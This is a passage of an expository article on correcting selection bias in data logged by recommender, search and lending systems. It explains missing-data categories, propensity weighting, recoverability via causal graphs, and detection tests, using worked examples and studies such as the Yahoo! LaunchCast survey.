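# Correcting Selection Bias in Data Collected by Deployed Algorithms

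## How deployed algorithms select the data they record

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from the cases that a question is about. For example, the people who answer a survey may not resemble the people who vote. Deployed algorithms can cause this error because their decisions affect which outcomes are recorded. Recommender systems, search engines and advertising systems determine which items a person sees, and lending models determine which applicants receive a loan. The operator then records what follows, such as a click, a rating or a repayment, but has no such outcome for a film that was never shown or an applicant who was rejected. An average over the recorded outcomes therefore describes the cases that the algorithm picked, and it can be far from the average over all cases.

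### What a log contains

Operators store these events in a log, a table with one row per event. A row usually holds some features of the person and the item, what the system displayed, and the outcome. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released a public example for research, a log from the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN. Each row gives the shopper's features (age, gender, past clicks), the item's features (price, brand, category), the item on display, its position among three slots, and whether the shopper clicked. It also gives the probability that the system would display that item in that slot, which many logs lack. The row has no outcome for items that the system could have displayed there but did not.

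For a week in November 2019, the shop ran two display rules side by side and assigned each page view to one of them at random. One rule picked items uniformly at random. The other, Bernoulli Thompson sampling, learned to favour items with a good click record while still trying the rest. In the campaign covering all 80 items, shoppers clicked on 0.35% of the random displays and 0.50% of those chosen by Thompson sampling. Each figure is correct for its own rule, but using the Thompson sampling log to estimate how often shoppers click on an item picked at random would give an answer 43% too high, even though that log is about nine times as large as the random one.

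Most logs cover only a small fraction of the possible cases. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) covers eleven months of activity by one million users of the music service Yandex.Music and includes 9.39 million tracks, which makes 9.4 trillion possible pairs of user and track. The 4.65 billion listens cover at most one pair in 2,000, and the likes and dislikes together cover at most one in 90,000. A flag in the data marks the 48.74% of listens that came from recommendations. The rest came from users' own searching and browsing, which also affects which pairs are recorded.

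### Two filters between a case and the log

A case's outcome is recorded only if the algorithm selects the case for display and the person then decides to respond. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (Nasraoui and Shafto, 2016) identifies algorithms and people as the two primary sources of bias in such data. It represents each entry as a triple: the input x that the algorithm presented, the person's label y, and a marker a, which is 1 if the person responded and 0 if not. When a is 0, the label is empty, although the person may well have had an opinion.

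The display filter is easy to overlook when the operator keeps no record of displays. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) examines academic libraries, which buy ebooks in large collections and count how often readers use them. A count of zero may mean either that nobody wanted the book or that no reader ever came across it. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) distinguishes exposure bias, which concerns items that never appeared, from selection bias (in a narrower sense than the one above), which concerns items that appeared but drew no interaction.

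The response filter can be severe for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI products. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of one coding assistant pressed a button on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses such ratings for the chatbot Claude, describes the raters as a self-selected subset and advises against comparing rates in this data with rates in general traffic.

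*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) measured the response filter more directly, using a 2006 survey of 5,400 listeners to Yahoo!'s LaunchCast internet radio. Listeners reported how often they rate a song they hear, depending on what they think of it. For songs they loved, 93.91% answered "very often", compared with 77.56% for songs they hated and 36.50% for songs that left them neutral. When asked whether their preferences affect whether they rate, 64.85% said yes. These answers are self-reported, but the question about rating frequency concerned songs already playing, so the display filter cannot account for the answers to it.

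The same listeners then each rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer in this sample than among the ratings the listeners had chosen to enter. The old and new ratings agreed well for the roughly 1,700 listener-song pairs in both sets, so changed opinions do not explain the gap. The gap does reflect the effects of both filters, though, because a LaunchCast station adapted to its listener's ratings and so played more of what that listener liked.

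The probability that the log records a given case is its *propensity*. When a case is recorded only if the system displays an item and the person responds, the propensity is the probability of display times the probability of a response once the item is displayed. If a system shows a film to 30% of a group and 2% of those who see it leave a rating, the propensity in that group is 0.6%. An operator can know the display probability exactly, having written the rule, but has to estimate the response probability from behaviour. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) bases its main distinction on who controls the selection. It calls a setting experimental when the system controls which outcomes become visible, as when it places advertisements, and observational when users take part in the selection, as when they pick the films they watch and rate.

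### A numerical example

The *target quantity* is the number an analyst wants to know for all cases, and it must be defined before it can be estimated. In *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that recommender research seldom states it, and they recommend fixing the unit of study, the outcome and the target population before building any model. In the following example, the unit is one user paired with one particular item, the outcome is whether that user would like it, and the target quantity is the share of all 1,000 users who would.

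Half of the users are in group A, where 80% would like the item, and half are in group B, where 20% would. The system records the opinions of 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Within each group, the users whose opinions it records are no different from the rest.

| | Users | Would like the item | Recorded | Recorded likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 400 | 450 | 360 |
| Group B | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
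| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 370 |

The true like rate is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The *naive estimate*, the average over recorded cases, is 370 out of 500, or 74%.

Collecting more data in the same way does not correct the bias. With 10,000 users, the log would hold 5,000 ratings and 3,700 likes, which is again 74%. The usual 95% margin of error would shrink from about 4 percentage points to about 1, so the estimate would look more precise but still be 24 points off.

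A formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows why. The error of the naive estimate is exactly

ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation, across all cases, between being in the log and having a high outcome, f is the fraction of cases in the log, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. In the example ρ is 0.48, f is one half and σ is 0.5, so the error is 0.48 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.24. The number of cases does not appear. Tenfold growth leaves all three factors where they were.

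Even a tiny correlation makes a log much less informative when the log covers a small fraction of the cases. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied the formula to a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. Across states, the correlation between being in the sample and voting for Donald Trump averaged about −0.0044. This made the 4,222 respondents in Texas no more informative about Trump's vote share than 19 randomly chosen voters. The same calculation for the example above gives 1/0.48², or about 4.3, so the 500 recorded ratings and the 5,000 are each about as informative as four ratings from randomly chosen users.

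### Three kinds of missing data

Whether anyone can correct the 74% depends on why the other 500 opinions are missing. Statisticians classify such reasons with a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates it with a school that records its pupils' age, gender and weight but is missing some of the weights.

Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when the chance of being recorded is unrelated to anything about the case. This happens in the school example when some pupils accidentally lose their questionnaires, and it would happen in the running example if the system tossed a coin for each user. If 500 records with 370 likes had been collected that way, the true like rate would be close to 74% and the naive estimate would need no correction.

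Data are *missing at random* (MAR) when, among cases with the same fully recorded features, whether a case is recorded is unrelated to its outcome. Suppose a school knows every pupil's age, but pupils aged 15 and over tend to refuse to give their weight. The weight data then include few older pupils, but those who answered still represent others of their age. The example with 1,000 users is also MAR, as long as the log includes every user's group. The recorded like rate in group A is 360 out of 450, or 80%, and the rate among the 50 missing members is also 80%.

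Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when whether they are recorded still depends on the unseen outcome, or on something unrecorded that is related to it. In the school, heavier pupils don't report their weight because they are heavy. Ratings are also MNAR when users who dislike an item leave without rating it. If nobody stored which users belong to group A and which to group B, the example becomes MNAR too, even though the system behaved the same way and the 500 ratings are unchanged. Whether data are MNAR therefore depends on both the selection process and what the log contains, and can't be determined from the distribution of ratings alone. Marlin and colleagues noted that the gap they found between chosen and random ratings is not conclusive proof of MNAR, and they also relied on survey answers.

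Mohan and Pearl note that several authors consider "missing at random" a misnomer, because the randomness holds only after conditioning on the recorded data. In recommender research, many papers apply MNAR to any non-random selection. *Retrievable but Unencountered* reports the usual reasoning, that feedback is MNAR because the system controls exposure. But a system that chooses what to display using only stored features produces data that are MAR in Rubin's sense. In *A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, Lyu, Dai and colleagues (2022) simulate a recommender that favours popular films. Ratings of obscure films are scarce, but the ratings are MAR because the log identifies every film.

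Some recommender papers use MAR for data selected by lottery, which is closer to missing completely at random. For *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) inserted randomly chosen videos into the feed of a Chinese video app and called the result "missing-at-random data", but they described an older dataset of the same design as missing completely at random. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Chen and Zhang, 2025) states that the naive estimate is unbiased under MAR. That is false in Rubin's terms, since the data in the running example are MAR and the naive estimate is 24 points too high. The paper then describes selection bias as MNAR, but introduces the standard correction with a propensity that depends only on recorded features, which amounts to assuming MAR. (Its own method also allows for unrecorded influences.) Other recommender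 papers keep to the statistical sense. *PUID* (2026), for instance, ties MNAR to how much the user likes the item. It is safer to ignore the label and check what the propensity in the formulas depends on.

### What a correction is for

In 2016, Nasraoui and Shafto set out to identify the conditions under which one can "undo" the biases of algorithms and people and obtain accurate estimates from biased data. Their paper mainly models systems that learn repeatedly from their own output. The 500 ratings in the example are enough to work out the true 50% if they include the group column, but no method can recover it without that column. Whether the bias can be corrected also depends on what the estimate is for, and three purposes recur.

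One purpose is to estimate an average, such as the share of all users who would like an item. The recorded cases then have to represent everybody, including the 450 members of group B who left no rating. Which filter counts as a source of bias depends on the average being estimated. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that on platforms that record clicks or views rather than ratings, the user's choice is the thing to predict. Correcting for that choice would remove the signal, so only the influence of the recommendations needs correcting.

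Another purpose is to evaluate a new policy (a rule for what to show) using the log of the old one. Companies want to do this because a live trial costs money and may expose customers to a bad rule. If the operator in the example is considering showing the item only to group A, the relevant like rate is 80%, not the naive 74% or the true overall 50%. Chaney and colleagues warn that tests on logged data favour systems similar to the one that produced the log, so a new design can lose the comparison just because it is different.

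The remaining purpose is to train a model, and here selection bias distorts the estimates of the errors that training tries to reduce. Schnabel and colleagues showed this with film ratings whose missing values they had filled in artificially, so they knew every true value. They revealed 5% of the ratings, with low ratings under-represented as in real logs, and compared two sets of predictions. One set was perfect except that it turned a number of one-star ratings into fives. The other did the same to four-star ratings, a much milder mistake. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but the naive estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which reverses the order, because the revealed data contained so few one-star ratings. Training guided by those estimates would favor the model that recommends films people hate. Inverse propensity scoring, which weights each recorded outcome by one divided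 by its propensity, gave 0.102 and 0.026 on average, using propensities that the experimenters had set themselves.

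## When accurate estimates are possible in principle

Inverse propensity scoring estimated the errors correctly for the film ratings because the experimenters had set the propensities themselves. Most analysts have a log and only partial knowledge of how it was collected. They first need to know whether the target quantity is *recoverable* (many statisticians say *identified*), meaning that the log and that knowledge together allow only one value for it. If several values remain possible, no method can determine which is correct, however many cases the log contains.

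### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose the log contains the 500 ratings from the running example, 370 of them likes, but nobody recorded whether each user belongs to group A or group B. The operator knows only that there are 1,000 users in total. Each of the following scenarios would, on average, produce this log.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who would like the item | 740 | 500 |
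| Propensity of users who would like it | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Propensity of users who would not | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Recorded likes | 370 | 370 |
| Recorded dislikes | 130 | 130 |
| True like rate | 74% | 50% |

World 2 is the original example without its group column. Of the 500 users who would like the item, the system recorded 370 (360 in group A and 10 in group B), or 74%. Of the 500 who would not, it recorded 130 (90 in group A and 40 in group B), or 26%. In World 1, the system tosses a fair coin for each user.

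Any estimate computed from the log is the same in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them. More users would not help, because likes and dislikes would grow in the same proportion in either world. Every true like rate from 37% to 87% fits the log for some pair of propensities, so the worst-case bounds are 37% and 87%.

Both worlds fit the log equally well, although World 1 may seem more natural because it is simpler. More generally, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for each MNAR model there is a MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well. The two models usually make different predictions for the missing outcomes. Comparing how well models fit therefore can't show whether data are MNAR.

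Knowledge about the system can determine which like rate is correct. If the operator knows that the system tossed coins, World 2 is ruled out and the like rate is 74%. If the operator knows that recording depended only on the group, and finds the group column, the like rate is 50%. Mohan and Pearl accordingly treat recoverability as a property of the target quantity and the assumptions, rather than of the data. *Recoverability of Joint Distribution from Missing Data* (Tian, 2016) defines a quantity as recoverable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observed data also give that quantity the same value. Worlds 1 and 2 produce the same observed data but different like rates, so the like rate is not recoverable without further assumptions.

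### Recoverable quantities can still be hard to estimate

Recoverability concerns what an analyst could work out from unlimited data. In *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021) argue that real samples require further assumptions, building on a 1997 result by Robins and Ritov. Suppose that the recorded features fully account for the selection and that every case has a reasonable chance of entering the log. If one of the features is continuous, so that no two cases share the same value, no estimator is guaranteed to be accurate even in a very large sample. The analyst has to add an assumption, for example that people with similar incomes have similar outcomes.

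One of their simulations divides the range of a feature into 100 times as many narrow bins as there are cases. From bin to bin, the probability of receiving a treatment and the probability of a good outcome alternate together between 0.1 and 0.9. The treatment has no effect, yet on average 82% of treated cases and 18% of untreated cases have a good outcome. Hardly any two cases fall into the same bin, so an estimator can't learn the pattern from the data. The estimators that used the true treatment probabilities had much smaller errors because they didn't need to learn it.

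The running example avoids this difficulty because it has only two groups, with dozens of ratings in each. A real log with hundreds of features is more like the simulation.

### Graphs with a node for "recorded"

Researchers often draw their assumptions about selection as a causal graph. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) explains the convention. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly influences. The graph doesn't specify how strong an influence is or what form it takes. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out any direct influence.

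Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, add a node S for whether a case enters the log. In the running example, the graph is

liking ← group → recorded

Two variables can be associated through any path of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Comparing only cases with the same value of a variable in the middle of a path blocks that path. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent among those cases. Here, users in the same group are equally likely to enter the log whether or not they like the item.

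The rule reverses for a *collider*, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A collider blocks the path unless it is held fixed. Suppose a platform mostly collects ratings of films that it advertises and films that users love. The variable "recorded" is then a collider between advertising and liking. The unadvertised films in the log are mostly ones that users loved, so advertised films look worse in the log even if advertising is unrelated to quality. Every analysis of a log holds "recorded" fixed, because a log contains only recorded cases.

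Bareinboim and colleagues proved a simple criterion for a graph of this kind. Without outside data, the distribution of an outcome Y given features X is recoverable if and only if Y is independent of S given X. When the condition holds, the distribution in the log is the correct one:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, S = 1)

The "only if" part means that when the condition fails, no procedure can recover the distribution unless the analyst adds assumptions that the graph doesn't contain. The simplest failing graph is X → Y → S, where the outcome affects whether a case is recorded. The proof constructs two models for this graph that give the same distribution of recorded cases. In the first, half of all outcomes are positive, and positive and negative cases are recorded with probabilities α and β. In the second, recording doesn't depend on the outcome, and a share α/(α + β) of all outcomes is positive.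 With α = 0.74 and β = 0.26, the first model is World 2 and the second is World 1.

Some comparisons remain accurate even under this kind of selection. If recording depends only on the outcome, it multiplies the odds of a like by the same factor in every group (0.74/0.26 in World 2). The ratio between two groups' odds (the *odds ratio*) is therefore the same in the log as among all users, although each group's logged like rate is wrong.

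### What unbiased data on some variables adds

In the running example, with the group as X, the theorem implies that the like rates of 80% in group A and 20% in group B can be recovered from the ratings alone, but the overall like rate can't be, because liking and recording are associated through the group. The 500 ratings come from 450 members of group A and 50 of group B, so we can't tell from them that the groups are equally large. With a membership list for all 1,000 users, we can see that they are and calculate the overall rate as 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.50.

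The general formula of Bareinboim and colleagues works in the same way. Let C be a set of further variables such that Y is independent of S given X and C. If the log contains X, C and Y, and an unbiased source such as a census or a customer database contains X and C, then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, C = c, S = 1) × P(C = c | X)

where the sum runs over all values c. The first factor comes from the log and the second from the unbiased source. The direct causes of recording are always a valid choice for C. Other sets can also block the paths, which helps when one of the direct causes is impossible to measure in the whole population.

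A lender is often in this position. In *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025), the outcome is default, X is income and S is whether the bank issued the loan. The bank has no repayment record for rejected applicants, but it may have their incomes, spending and existing loans. If these account for the bank's decisions, it can estimate the default rate among issued loans for each combination of these variables, then average those rates over all applicants. This method fails if, for example, loan officers also relied on unrecorded interview impressions that predict default.

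Randomised experiments don't remove the need for outside data. *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian, 2015) distinguishes selection bias from confounding, in which a common cause affects both a treatment and its outcome. Randomising the treatment removes confounding, but the participants may still differ from everyone else. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) simulates a drug trial that enrols severely ill patients with probability 0.7 and mildly ill ones with probability 0.3. Half of all patients are severely ill, but 70% of those in the trial are, so the trial estimates the average effect for a sicker population. Researchers can correct the estimate by calculating the effect separately for severe and mild cases and weighting each by its share of all patients, if they know those shares from outside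 the trial. The same applies to a live test of a new app design that reaches mostly heavy users.

In a recommender log, the two kinds of bias overlap because displaying an item is both a treatment the user receives and a condition for recording the user's response. An unrecorded factor that affects both display and liking biases estimates whichever way display is viewed, and recommender researchers usually call it an unmeasured confounder.

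### Gaps in several variables

A graph with a single node for "recorded" treats each case as either in the log or absent from it. The missingness graphs of Mohan and Pearl give each variable with gaps its own node for whether its value is recorded, and keep incomplete rows as part of the data. Mohan and Pearl call a quantity recoverable if some procedure gives a consistent estimate of it, meaning one that converges to the true value as the data grow, for every strictly positive distribution that the assumptions allow. In a strictly positive distribution, every combination of values occurs among the recorded cases. If a combination were absent, the missing cases for it could have any values.

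The derivation for data missing at random (MAR) takes three steps. In the school example, older pupils tend not to report their weight, and the goal is to estimate the joint distribution of age A, gender G and obesity O.

1. Split the target into two factors, which is possible for any distribution: P(G, O, A) = P(G, O | A) × P(A).
2. Restrict the first factor to pupils who gave their weight. Its value stays the same, because among pupils of the same age, answering is independent of gender and obesity.
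3. Replace O with the recorded value O*, which equals O for every pupil who answered.

The result is P(G, O* | A, answered) × P(A), and the school can calculate both factors. It still needs the ages of pupils who didn't answer to calculate P(A). If obese pupils withhold their weight because they are obese, step 2 fails, because answering then depends on obesity even among pupils of the same age.

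Some MNAR data are still recoverable. Mohan and Pearl give an abstract case with two variables, each of which affects whether the other is recorded. For example, suppose 1,000 users have opinions on a film and its sequel. Users who like the sequel rate the film with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.4. Users who like the film rate the sequel with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.5.

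| | Users | Rated both | Rated both, divided by the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like both | 400 | 288 | 288 / (0.8 × 0.9) = 400 |
| Like only the film | 100 | 36 | 36 / (0.4 × 0.9) = 100 |
| Like only the sequel | 200 | 80 | 80 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 200 |
| Like neither | 300 | 60 | 60 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 300 |

Half of the users like the film, but among those who rated both the film and the sequel, 324 out of 464, or 70%, like it. The data are MNAR because recording depends on opinions that are partly missing. But the analyst can find the four probabilities by counting. For example, among users who rated the sequel and liked it, 80% also rated the film. This is the true probability because whether a user rates the film depends only on their opinion of the sequel, which the log contains for these users. Dividing by the probabilities then gives the correct number of users in every row.

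This method works only if an opinion has no effect on whether it is recorded. Mohan and Pearl give the example of a survey in which the very rich and the very poor are reluctant to reveal their income. The income distribution then cannot be recovered from the survey, even with infinitely many answers. Additional structure can sometimes help, such as a *shadow variable*, a recorded feature that is related to the outcome but has no influence of its own on whether the outcome is recorded.

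### Four conditions behind most corrections

Most corrections for selection bias rely on four conditions:

- *No unmeasured confounder.* Among cases with the same recorded features, entering the log is independent of the outcome.
- *Full support.* Every case that matters for the target quantity has a propensity above zero.
- *Correct propensities or a correct outcome model.* The analyst knows or can accurately estimate either the propensities or the outcomes to expect from the recorded features.
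- *An outcome that selection does not change.* Recording a case reveals its outcome without altering it.

The requirement for correct propensities or a correct outcome model concerns estimation, while the other three conditions together make the target quantity recoverable. Tests can detect some violations, but analysts can rarely confirm from the log alone that a condition holds, so it matters which conditions the system's design can guarantee.

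Suppose a system decides whether to display an item using a set of inputs, such as the user's past clicks and the item's price, and a random number. Among cases with identical inputs, only the random number determines whether the system displays the item, and that number is unrelated to the user's opinion of the item. Display is therefore independent of opinion given the inputs, even if the inputs predict opinions very well. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) uses this property to treat algorithmic decisions as natural experiments. The choice of display has no unmeasured confounders as long as the log contains all the inputs and the analyst accounts for them.

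Analysts often fail to use information in the log that could correct the bias. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) simulates a team that personalises its recommendations with two features, then drops one to save engineering costs. The team trains its new model on the previous day's log, which comes from the system that used both. The log still contains the dropped feature, but the new model doesn't use it, so the feature acts as a confounder. The model misjudges some items and the click rate falls. The click rate recovers a day later, when the training log comes from the simpler system. But if the team compares the two systems in a live test and trains both on a pooled log, the loss lasts as long as the test.

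If the log lacks the inputs, the error can reverse a decision. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) simulates a choice between an item that 70% of all users like and a niche item that its fans always like and other users never do. If half of the users are fans and the system shows each user the more suitable item 90% of the time, the niche item succeeds in 90% of its recorded displays, although only 50% of all users like it. An analyst who doesn't know which users are fans would therefore wrongly pick the niche item. In the simulation, weighting by how often the system showed each item did not help, and the propensities still passed standard checks.

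The system cannot control the user's response. For clicks this need not matter, because the system can record either a click or no click for each display. But a rating exists only if the user decides to give one, and the LaunchCast listeners said that this depends on how they feel about the song. Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed people about films and the reasons for their ratings. In two months they obtained 707 ratings from 552 people, who tended to rate the films they liked. Ratings can therefore be MNAR even if the system displays items entirely at random.

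Full support depends on how the system uses its random draws. Narita and Yata's property also holds for a rule with no randomness, but such a rule gives some cases a propensity of zero. If a lender rejects everyone with a credit score below 600, its log contains nothing about how applicants with a score of 500 would have repaid. Only cases close to the threshold are informative, since applicants just above and just below it are nearly alike. Narita and Yata apply this idea to US pandemic relief funding for hospitals, which followed a fixed eligibility rule. In a simple regression, each additional $1 million was associated with 5.58 more COVID-19 patients in hospital. When they instead used the variation around the eligibility threshold, the estimated effect was zero or negative. That estimate describes hospitals near the threshold and may not hold for others.

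A system that randomises can also log the exact probability of each display. Aronow and colleagues observe that many recommender systems make random choices but don't record the probabilities. Analysts then adjust for the inputs and face the estimation problem described above, because the inputs are numerous and small differences in them can greatly change the probability. Logging the probabilities avoids this problem for the display, but not for the user's response.

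In missingness graphs, the last condition is the rule that no arrow leads from a "recorded" node to any of the variables under study. Tian justifies it by assuming that the data-generating process does not depend on which values are missing. Recommendations can violate this assumption, since people may come to like a song because a service keeps playing it. The usual remedy is to define the outcome as what the user would think if the system displayed the item. The 50% in the example is then the like rate if everyone were shown the item, which may differ from the share of users who would like it without any recommendation. This remedy fails when showing an item to one user affects another's outcome. If a travel site recommends the same hotel to everyone and it fills up, the booking rate from the old log no longer applies.

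## How biased selection is detected

Analysts can use a log to rule out some assumptions about how the operator collected it, but not to confirm any of them. They can test more assumptions if they also have a random sample or a natural experiment.

### Tests that need only the log

The simplest test compares recording rates across known features. In the running example, the log contains ratings from 450 of the 500 members in group A and 50 of the 500 in group B. If the system had ignored the groups, the difference between their recording rates would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The actual difference is 80 points, so the data are not missing completely at random (MCAR). The test requires the membership list as well as the ratings.

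The naive estimate can be correct even when MCAR is false. If both groups liked the item at the same rate, the uneven recording would not bias the estimate. Here the recorded like rates are 80% and 20%, so the estimate is biased.

The naive estimate can also be wrong when the test passes. Suppose the operator has lost the group column and knows only whether each user has a phone or a computer, which is unrelated to group and taste. The test passes because the log covers half of the phone users and half of the computer users, but the naive estimate is still 74% instead of 50%.

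More tests become available when several variables have gaps. Mohan and Pearl proved that the missing at random (MAR) assumption has testable consequences if and only if at least two variables have gaps. The earlier example of a film and its sequel meets that condition. If those data were MAR, then among users who rated the sequel, the ones who liked it and the ones who disliked it would be equally likely to have rated the film:

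P(rated film | rated and liked sequel) = P(rated film | rated and disliked sequel)

Both sides can be counted. Of the 460 users who rated the sequel and liked it, 368 (80%) also rated the film. Of the 240 who rated it and disliked it, 96 (40%) did. The data are therefore not MAR, and the failed equation also suggests a repair, which is to add an arrow from opinion of the sequel to "film recorded" in the assumed graph. (This applies to MAR as defined earlier, in terms of fully recorded features. Rubin's original version also lets recording depend on values that are missing for other cases, and it is untestable.)

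The test can miss the most worrying kind of selection. Suppose 1,000 users have opinions on two unrelated films, and half like each film. They rate a film with probability 0.74 if they like it and 0.26 if they don't. Among users who rated the first film, half also rated the second, whether or not they liked the first. The data therefore pass the test, even though each film has a like rate of 74% in the log and 50% among all users. If tastes in the two films had been related, the test could have detected the bias.

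This is a general limit. Mohan and Pearl prove that no data can refute the claim that a variable's own value has no effect on whether it is recorded, given the other variables. If an analyst assumes MCAR in the running example and fills in the 500 missing opinions with a 74% like rate, the recorded and missing cases will always have the same rate, so comparing them does not test the assumption. The same limit is why no test on the log can distinguish the two worlds of the previous section, in which the same 500 ratings came from like rates of 74% and 50%.

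Some models of data missing not at random (MNAR) can still be tested. Under Mohan and Pearl's rule, an independence in the graph is testable if it still holds among the cases where all the variables involved are recorded. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) extends the tests to models where the recording of each variable may depend on any variable except itself. The film and its sequel fit that description, and their model can be checked by adding up the estimated numbers of users. Dividing the complete cases by their estimated probabilities gave 400, 100, 200 and 300 users, which add up to the true total of 1,000. The total would have been wrong if half of the users had rated everything and the rest nothing, because the estimated probabilities would all be 1 and the sum would be 500. But the two unrelated films above would pass this check too.

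Testing a model on ratings held back from the same log, as machine learning teams usually do, cannot reveal selection bias. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, describe an extreme case in which users submit only five-star ratings. A model trained on this log predicts five stars for everything and makes no errors on the held-back ratings, even if users would give every unrated item one star. Checks on fitted propensities are also limited to what the log contains.

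### Comparing the log with a random sample

Suppose the operator in the running example picks 200 of the 1,000 users at random, asks each about the item and gets 100 likes. The like rate is 50% in the sample and 74% in the log. The standard error is about 3.5 points for the sample, 2 for the log and 4 for the difference between them. The 24-point gap is six times the standard error of the difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

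The gap shows that the naive estimate is wrong but not why. If the operator has the group column, it can repeat the comparison within each group. The sample would contain about 100 members of each group, with like rates near 80% and 20%, the same as in the log. Group membership would then explain the whole gap, as the MAR assumption requires.

A comparison on a small sample can find no gap even when the log is biased. With 200 users, an error of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. Within group B, where the log has only 50 ratings, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a 10-point error would often go undetected. Errors in different groups can also cancel. If the log overstates the like rate by 20 points among younger users and understates it by 20 points among an equal number of older users, the overall averages agree.

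The sample must also be random in practice. If half of the 200 users ignore the question, the answers again come from people who chose to respond. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (2023) also mentions that business rules may keep a supposedly randomised dataset from being fully unbiased.

### The Yahoo! music study

The LaunchCast study described earlier is a comparison of this kind. Between 22 August and 12 September 2006, 35,786 American users of the radio service followed a link in its player to a survey and ten songs to rate. Marlin and colleagues supplied the artist, title and a thirty-second clip for each song. They then looked up the listeners' earlier ratings of any of the 1,000 songs from which the ten were drawn. Most of their analysis covers the 5,400 people with at least ten of these earlier ratings.

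The ratings listeners chose to enter included many high scores, as do those in the film datasets EachMovie, MovieLens and Netflix. On YouTube, about 90% of ratings were the maximum. Marlin and colleagues considered whether most people like most things or whether people mostly come across and rate what they like. The logged ratings fit both explanations, but the ratings of the random songs support the second, since the same listeners gave those songs far fewer high ratings.

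Marlin and colleagues also compared the ratings song by song, using the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. The median song scored 0.875 bits. For comparison, the like rates of 74% and 50% in the running example differ by 0.36 bits. Some of the difference for each song is due to chance, because this comparison used only the 5,400 participants, who gave about 54 random ratings per song.

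Part of the explanation comes from the survey, in which listeners said they rate songs they love or hate much more often than songs that leave them neutral. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues attribute this to the design of the service. Rating was a listener's only way to influence which songs the station played, so listeners had a reason to rate songs they felt strongly about. The researchers expect users of other systems to behave differently if the incentives differ.

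Listeners said in the survey that they rate songs they hate almost as readily as songs they love, so a station that played songs at random would have collected many low ratings. This suggests that listeners' choices about which songs to rate did not produce the gap alone. Much of it presumably arose because the station played what each listener liked. *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Ling, Yang et al., 2012) calls the gap "compelling evidence" that users do not rate a random selection of the songs they come across. The survey is better evidence of this, because the gap also reflects which songs the station played.

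The songs were chosen at random, but the 5,400 listeners were volunteers who rated songs regularly. All 1,000 songs already had at least 500 ratings, so the study provides no evidence about obscure music.

Yahoo! released the data for research, with about 250,000 self-chosen ratings from 15,400 users and 54,000 ratings of random songs from the 5,400 participants. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, used the data to show how selection bias affects model comparisons. They trained several models on self-chosen ratings only. On held-back ratings of the same kind, a simple clustering model that ignored selection predicted better than two versions of it that modelled selection. On the random songs, both of those versions were clearly better. A company that tested only on its log would have picked the wrong model for recommending songs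 that people have not yet rated.

### A natural experiment on Amazon

A random sample shows whether a log is unrepresentative. Measuring how much of the recorded behaviour the algorithm caused is a separate problem. On Amazon, about 30% of product page visits came from clicks on recommendations, but someone who clicks on a recommended hat while buying gloves might have searched for a hat anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) estimates how many of these visits would have happened without the recommendations.

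The browsing logs came from Internet Explorer users who had installed the Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. They covered 23.4 million visits by 2.1 million users to 1.38 million Amazon products between September 2013 and May 2014. Amazon's links contain a code for where the visitor came from, so the researchers could separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, such as those from search.

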